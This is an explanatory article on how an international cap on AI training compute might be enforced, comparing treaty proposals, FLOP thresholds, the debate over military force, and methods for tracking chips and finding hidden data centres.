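# Enforcing an international limit on AI training compute without military force

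## What the agreement would limit, and why enforcement is disputed

An international limit on AI training compute is a proposed treaty under which states would agree not to train AI models with more than a set amount of computation. "Compute" means both that computation and the chips that supply it. Supporters want the limit to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, which they fear humans could not control. No such treaty is in force, but several groups have drafted or sketched one since 2023. Much of the argument about their work is over whether governments could enforce the limit on each other through inspection, trade pressure and diplomacy, or only by bombing data centres and watching everyone who owns a powerful computer.

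### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model is a collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that no programmer chooses. A fairly short program sets them at random, runs examples through the model and adjusts each number slightly in whichever direction improves the output. A training run repeats that adjustment for weeks or months. Developers begin with pre-training on an enormous body of text and other data, then move to post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or solve harder problems. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines training as any process that optimises the model's numbers, which includes later fine-tuning but not writing a better prompt.

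Training compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia that treaty drafters use as a yardstick, has a rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If an H100 sustains half its rated speed, one chip would need about 256 years for that run, sixteen chips would need sixteen years, and a thousand would need about three months. In practice, a cap on FLOP is therefore a cap on how many chips anyone may gather undetected.

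Treaty designers focus on chips because code is so hard to control. A training method can be emailed and copied for free. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make them. MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft points out that Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML produces. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit where Scher and colleagues work.) Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training a leading model takes thousands. The biggest data centres are also hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Some of the checking could be simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit a site, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.

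People who want no treaty agree that chips are important. In a post about keeping the United States ahead of China, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development. It says Chinese laboratories have still stayed close because of talent, loopholes in American export controls, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Controlling hardware can slow a determined developer considerably, but it leaves other ways to make progress.

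### Why some people want a limit

The case for a limit rests on the claim that nobody knows how to give an AI system reliable goals. Training shapes a model's behaviour without showing anyone why it behaves as it does. Scher and colleagues argue that with a superintelligent system, the first serious mistake might be permanent. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance below 10%.

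The limit has to be international because rivals would catch up with anyone who stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Some people doubt that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, or that it is coming soon. Others accept that the stakes are enormous and conclude that their own country should build it first. Anthropic's post mainly argues for this second view, and treats chips as a source of leverage over a rival. Both groups see even mild enforcement as a burden with little benefit.

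### Two designs

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and bring in other states over time. The earlier text that accompanied the book had fifteen council members with one vote each. The newer draft gives up that breadth for speed and a closer match to where power over AI lies. A technical body would do the daily work.

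Members would ban training runs above a compute threshold and require approval and monitoring for runs in a band below it. They would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory, and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips. People could keep using existing models, and narrow applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would continue. The halt might last decades. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to remove its capacity to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and propose a staged route that begins with transparency measures.

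The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and five co-authors wrote it as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend the deal but put the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to the summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

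The core of Plan A is mutual inspection. Both governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that the other side may audit. Each country continues to regulate its own companies. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, reports the team's estimate that the two powers could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

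The MIRI draft is meant to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, while Plan A lets them improve at an agreed pace. Under Plan A, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI ability together, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The proposals also differ on research. The MIRI draft would forbid the most dangerous work, while Plan A would make AI companies publish their research so that rivals and outside scientists can see what they are doing.

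These choices follow from different guesses about how long a deal can last. Alexander points to the American-Russian nuclear treaties START and New START, which held for decades before a suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years. Plan A's designers expect their agreement to decay too, and want the safety work finished before it does. But in an online discussion of the plan, one AI Futures Project author said that a stricter halt, which they call Plan S, might even be better.

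### The argument over airstrikes

The dispute over force goes back to an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter that day had asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky thought this far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years, and tracking of every GPU sold (GPUs are the most common kind of AI chip).

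The article became notorious for its passage on enforcement. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should put preventing human extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

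Two days later he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He meant conventional strikes, and he would accept the risk that the country attacked would retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if it had threatened to. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He also thought the plan was hopeless if it required every country to join voluntarily.

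Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He condemned private violence as wrong and useless, and distinguished it from state force that follows rules everyone can learn, and so can be avoided. He complained that opponents had invented a quotation about "bombing" data centres. In his example, North Korea steals chips for an unmonitored site. He argued that the great powers should first tell North Korea plainly to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons only if diplomacy failed.

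Critics had read the article less charitably. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* accused Yudkowsky of asking people to fear a hypothetical killing by AI more than the nuclear war his own remedy might cause. The headline omits that he wanted neither, but he did rank advanced AI as the worse danger. On the Effective Altruism Forum, in the debate under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader described the proposal as an advance commitment to pre-emptive strikes, including against nuclear powers, which matches Yudkowsky's own account. Another reader of the TIME article pointed out that the Osirak raid is not a precedent, because no treaty sanctioned it and international law did not permit it.

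A threat of military force could fail in practice, since a nuclear-armed state might well take it for a bluff, and giving in would invite further ultimatums. Governments frightened enough to risk war over a data centre would also be frightened enough to cut off the offending state's chips, trade and internet connections first.

The 2023 article includes almost no steps between the discovery of a cluster and the airstrike. It has no inspections, sanctions or procedure for deciding who is right. The two later designs add many of the missing steps, but both still allow force. MIRI's draft keeps military action as a last resort, and Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each power can disable or destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much the steps before force can accomplish.

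### Detection, penalties and civil liberties

Whether states could detect a violation is largely a technical question, and the optimistic figures come from people who favour a deal. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the Plan A team's own assessment, some essential verification systems do not yet exist, and some of the core work is behind schedule or has not started. He adds that the two sides would still have to trust the first declarations of who owns what, the inspectors, and their equipment.

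Detecting a violation does not end it, since a government could break the agreement openly and dare the others to respond. MIRI's draft offers sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans before harsher measures, while the book's online companion, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, concedes that military force "may be required" against a determined holdout. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept down the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. On MIRI's premise, a single comparable failure with AI could kill everyone. Plan A, which aims for about a decade and expects some cheating, can tolerate weaker penalties, provided the cheating stays small and slow.

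Enforcement could also affect people who never meant to break any rule. Yudkowsky answers the charge that a ban needs a worldwide tyranny by pointing out that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone on Earth obey the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but reply that the present course is worse because it may leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That reply would persuade only readers who expect superintelligence.

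The burden would also be uneven. Few people own sixteen H100s, so chip rules would barely affect most of the public. Research rules would fall on thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, whose work and conversations are much harder to check than a warehouse of processors. Without research rules, however, the chip rules would have to cover more and more hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

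## Setting the limit

Nobody has a scientific way to choose a cap on training compute, and the published proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) both set the limit at 10²⁷. Miotti's figure had risen a thousandfold in two years, from 10²⁴ in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists it as that paper's strict limit in a comparison of the proposals.

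| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Monitored, reported or licensed above | Caps on speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | None, but clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in monitored sites | 230 |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None | 230 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No fixed figure | No fixed figure | 2,300 |
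| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with licences from 10¹⁷ | 230,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, with reporting from 10¹⁸ | 230,000 |

The last column expresses each ban in terms of hardware, assuming that an H100 delivers about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, half its rated speed.

Most of the proposals allow training in a range below the banned level but require developers to report it. In the MIRI draft, monitoring this range also helps the treaty's technical body notice early if small models begin to perform better than their training compute would suggest, so that it can tighten the limits. The body can also exempt particular safe uses from the ban.

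MIRI's separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these have weights (the numbers that make up the model) that anyone can download. A treaty cannot recall those files, so the limit would forbid anyone to use more than 10²³ additional FLOP to improve them.

Aguirre also limits how fast a finished system may run, because a model can often solve harder problems if it does more computation for each answer. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that sets out the caps, he equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about a thousand H100s running inference, so his cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 100,000 of them. Speed caps can also slow cheating, since a cluster held to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the cap in *A Narrow Path*, would take about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations.

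### Where today's models fall

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, took about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers would get from Grok 4's training compute to 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. Informal estimates put the largest models of 2026 slightly above 10²⁷ FLOP.

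When Aguirre proposed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, no existing model had used that much training compute. A ban above that level would have stopped the next generation of models, but today it would probably apply to the current generation.

MIRI's limit is 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4, so developers could not train a model on that scale again. Arms control has precedents for setting a limit below what the parties already possess. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

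The limit is also a tenth of the level at which European law starts to impose extra duties. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ under the American AI Diffusion Framework. Both trigger requirements rather than a ban. A government that starts imposing extra duties at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to explain why training above a tenth of that should be illegal.

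### Why sixteen chips

A ban on large training runs fails if people can do them on hardware that inspectors never see. Scher and colleagues therefore require any cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen chips at 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about two weeks and 10²⁴ takes about four years. The owner of sixteen chips can run small experiments freely but would need years to break the ban.

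Scher and colleagues' own estimates are half as long, at 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers. An H100 processes these twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers used in the longer estimates. Anyone evading the limit would presumably use the faster format, so two years is the safer figure for planning.

Small clusters are a greater concern for post-training. By the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Someone improving an existing open model, rather than training one from scratch, could break the rules within half a year without owning a cluster large enough to declare.

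Cheats could also combine several small clusters. The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. It limits the chips' total memory as well as their speed. Even so, ten sixteen-chip clusters in ten towns could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under five months if the training method worked over slow connections. Such methods are improving. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training about a hundredfold, with comparable results.

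A smaller cap would make this harder, and Scher and colleagues say the cap might have to drop to eight chips. They set it at sixteen partly because small clusters are difficult to find.

### How algorithmic progress weakens a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations by improving the model's architecture, selecting better data or changing the training procedure. The threefold annual reduction that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues.

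If that rate continues and the limit doesn't change, training will take 3⁵, or 243, times less compute after five years. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP now, about half of what went into Grok 4. After ten years the factor would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the same legal run would be equivalent to 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP now, more than a hundred times Grok 4's training compute. By then, even a two-week run on sixteen unmonitored chips would be equivalent to slightly more than Grok 4's training compute.

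To hold AI ability steady, governments would have to lower the ban's threshold to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years and 1.7 × 10¹⁹ after ten. A single H100 can perform 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in under ten hours, so inspectors probably could not enforce a limit that low.

The compute needed to reach a given capability may also be falling faster than threefold a year. Aguirre cites a similar historical figure, 2.5-fold a year, for image recognition. But MIRI's researchers, looking at more recent data, think the fall is now much faster than threefold. If the true rate were tenfold a year, a fixed limit would loosen 100,000-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

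Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold saving in compute to the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues worry about another such jump because it might come with little warning.

These rates apply when anyone may do the research. MIRI's draft would restrict that research, largely to slow this erosion. AI systems that can do research themselves would tend to speed it up, since they could find efficiencies that make up for limits on hardware.

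Treaty designers expect to revise their limits. Miotti would have member states meet at least once a year to review the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that can act quickly, guided by standard tests. The panel could lower the limit when a model reaches a given score with less compute than any earlier model. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change a limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve. This requirement could easily become a sticking point, because each cut would make some lawful training illegal and the two countries with the most to lose would each have a veto.

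### Is FLOP a good measure of danger?

Critics object that a FLOP limit measures only the computation used in training, and more computation does not always make a model more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 to general disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. With GPT-5, OpenAI abandoned its pattern of making each GPT model about a hundred times larger than the last, which would have required around 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training.

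Developers can also keep their counted training compute low on purpose. They can distil a very large model into a small one that takes little compute to train, or let a model compute for longer when someone uses it, which a training cap does not limit.

Supporters of compute caps concede much of this. Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy, and Miotti wrote a similar admission into his treaty. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. Inspectors can estimate a training run's total FLOP before it begins. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

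A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which avoided disputes over the meaning of words.

Better accounting can close some of the gaps. Aguirre would count a large model's training compute toward the total for any smaller model distilled from it. This should work for companies that keep honest records, but it would do little about someone who distils a downloaded model on sixteen unmonitored chips, because nobody would ask to see their records.

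Aguirre's speed cap limits heavy computation when a model is run. Scher and colleagues focus on training because controls on inference would be more invasive. Their approach depends on halting training before anyone produces a model that would be dangerous to run. If such a model already exists when the treaty begins, they say, governments would have to control inference as well. The treaty's starting date therefore matters as much as its compute limit.

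The objection that FLOP is only a loose proxy for danger is stronger against a high limit than a low one. A limit near the suspected danger point could allow dangerous training runs, while the main drawback of a limit far below it is lost money and useful technology.

### How low to go

Scher and colleagues accept that drawback. Nobody knows how much training it would take to produce a superintelligence, so they set the limit at a level where they do not expect models to be dangerous, with some margin in case algorithms improve.

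The drawback is that many more people could break the rule, since about 230 H100s running for 100 days would be enough. At 2025 prices those chips cost around $7 million, which a large university, a medium-sized company or a rich individual could afford. The monitored band, which starts a hundred times lower, would cover many more developers, and no one has a good count of them. Epoch AI warns that at 10²³ FLOP, well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

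A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would affect far fewer people. Exceeding that limit in 100 days would take about 230,000 H100s, worth about $7 billion. Aguirre argues that checking such a limit would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate, and that the chips could report how much computing they do without revealing data or models. His reporting tier, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP like the European threshold, would be larger but still manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028.

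However, a limit this high leaves almost no margin for error. The treaty permits a dangerous model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. One that takes 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would come under the limit within eight months if the compute needed to train it fell threefold each year. Aguirre expects that the limit may have to be lowered.

The higher limit is also much easier to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites become hard to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, a site of that size could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a twenty-third of Aguirre's limit but more than forty times MIRI's. Enforcing MIRI's limit therefore depends on tracing chips before anyone can gather them at a hidden site.

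## Tracking chips and finding hidden data centres

Inspectors can trace a chip most easily as it leaves the factory, because so few companies can make one.

### From the factory to the data centre

The supply of advanced AI chips has other bottlenecks besides TSMC and ASML, whose extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it and feeds it data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC also dominates the next step, joining processor and memory in a single package, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

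A treaty could station inspectors at these few places. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would record each chip at the fabrication plant, or fab, and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery until technicians install it in a declared facility. A registry would list who holds each chip, and the holder would have to report any sale, move or scrapping. Officials would by default refuse sales of chips and chipmaking equipment outside the treaty area. Any fab whose output they could not track would have to stop producing AI chips. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production everywhere by closing a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether this is technically possible, not what it would cost.

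A registry can go out of date, so researchers have proposed chips whose location can be verified remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. Robi Rahman of MIRI argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that if enough chips supported these checks, the authorities would either find a hidden network or notice that a large number of chips had stopped responding.

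Anyone who extracted a chip's key could answer the location check from somewhere else, and many chips already in use lack the firmware for the check, a gap that will last until those chips are gone. Nvidia has also resisted. In late 2025 Congress was debating a Chip Security Act that would require location checks in exported chips. A news story from that November, *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*, quotes Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., warning that compulsory kill switches or backdoors would be "a gift to hackers". A location check does not need the ability to switch a chip off, but it does add security-critical code to hardware that customers want to control themselves.

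### China's own chips

China is building a separate supply chain, whose chips would be harder for outsiders to count, but it has not got very far. Epoch AI finds that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale leading models require. It also finds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. China seems to be short of high-bandwidth memory as well. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

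According to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026), 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A treaty would still have to cover Chinese fabs, and the United States would want its own people inside them. Export controls may be adding to the number of plants that inspectors would have to watch, because they give China a reason to replace ASML, TSMC and the foreign memory makers.

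Secret fabs are a more distant problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can secretly build a fab for advanced AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex. That could change if algorithms improve until simpler chips are enough, but the fab would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### The record of American export controls

The American attempt to keep AI chips out of China is the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. The Commerce Department restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more advanced H200 (The Wire China, 2026).

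Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI based this estimate on two kinds of evidence. Court cases and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by smugglers or went missing. Reporting from inside China gives a rough idea of how many dealers there are and how much each sells. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that the known cases make up between 10% and 80% of the total, and took its central figure of 25% partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.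 The estimate therefore cannot show how good the authorities are at catching smugglers, because it already assumes what share of smuggling is detected.

Trade statistics provide an independent check on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* described the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A treaty's accountants would look for discrepancies like this, which they could find without on-site inspections.

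Inspecting data centres in person has proved less reliable than it sounds. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports allegations that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on, mostly to China. The group allegedly set up dummy servers to satisfy American inspectors. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis (2026), reporting for Reuters, mention surveillance video of workers using hair dryers to loosen the labels on real servers and move them to the dummies.

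On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his companies to hide orders for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider, and for customers in China. One defendant is awaiting trial and two, including Shao, are at large, so no court has tested the allegation.

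Nvidia had already tried to count Megaspeed's chips. The provider had imported at least 136,000, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI cites both figures and includes the missing 50,000 in its total. In April, Epoch AI assumed that Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian buyer were different companies. Prosecutors have since connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, so Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

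An inspector who reads labels can be fooled with a hair dryer, so a treaty would have to require each machine to answer a cryptographic challenge or run a test that a dummy could not pass. The supplier's sales records showed that chips were missing, but only after they had gone. Regular location reports would have shown this much earlier.

The American authorities have had some success against individual firms. Fortune (2026) counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for the illegal transfer of semiconductor technology to China. Most of that was a single $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which had shipped $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. In December 2025, the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced another case, which led to guilty pleas and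 the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The ring had sought about 7,000 chips, which The Wire China calls a relatively small number. On the day of the announcement, Trump's decision on the H200 made some of the chips in the case legal to sell.

A treaty would have a large advantage over these controls because China, as a member, would have promised to police dealers in restricted chips. Reselling those chips is currently legal in China, and the Chinese government has little reason to help American investigators. But if the Chinese or American government decided to cheat, it could hide chips with far more money and secrecy than any smuggling ring.

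### Counting the chips that already exist

Even perfect controls on new chips would not cover those already in use. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies find these by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power data and informants. If the controls cover every new chip, this search has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many AI chips can be traced from public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres accounted for only about three million, or 15%. (These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than chips, since Epoch AI's own total is about 20 million H100-equivalents.) The catalogue includes only large and visible sites, so a determined government should do far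 better than 15%. The owners of most AI compute are also easy to approach, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

The remaining 4.5 million are harder to account for. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

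Even the starting total is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how it counted Oracle's chips, which lowered its estimate of the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was as large as the whole unexplained remainder. Counts for China are even less reliable, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat them as lower bounds.

The stock has grown a good deal since those estimates. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, the chips Google uses, with the combined computing power of about two million H100s, or a tenth of the earlier world total.

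These numbers make Plan A's estimate that the two powers could find 98.5% of existing chips look optimistic. That would leave about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips unfound, which is less than half Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. But Plan A assumes that both governments can demand company records, and smuggled chips are hidden mainly from the American government. China could probably find most of the smuggled chips on its own territory if it wanted to, so the estimate depends on whether China would declare them.

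### Looking for the buildings

Where records are missing, investigators have to look for the data centres themselves. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American survey data in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, which would not look unusual in satellite images.

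In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their detection boundary of about 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis, and four misses are too few to locate it precisely. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

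The boundary will also move as hardware improves, because overhead sensors detect heat and newer chips do more computation per watt. If chips become twice as efficient, a 10-megawatt site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records are an independent clue because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the level of a 100-chip site, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other American businesses use similar amounts of power. The method also needs help from the electricity company, whose records won't include a site that generates its own power.

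States can also use their own intelligence to look for hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking a treaty by how much access they need, and national technical means need the least. Satellites are the most useful of these. Intercepted communications are less useful because the heavy data traffic of a normal training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but they must be placed nearby, so they can only check sites already under suspicion. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need the suspected state's permission to fly over it.

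For small sites, the best source of information may be the people who buy, install and repair the chips, any of whom may talk. A programme to reward them could start at once because it needs no new hardware. The American securities regulator already pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Rahman rates such programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states, since one country's programme cannot easily reach people inside another's secret project. Small sites also employ fewer people who might come forward.

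Payments for AI hardware can also be traced. Rahman argues that private buyers in market economies would struggle to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it unnoticed, even if they split up the purchases, because bank investigators already look for this tactic in money laundering. A purchase of a few million dollars would be much easier to miss.

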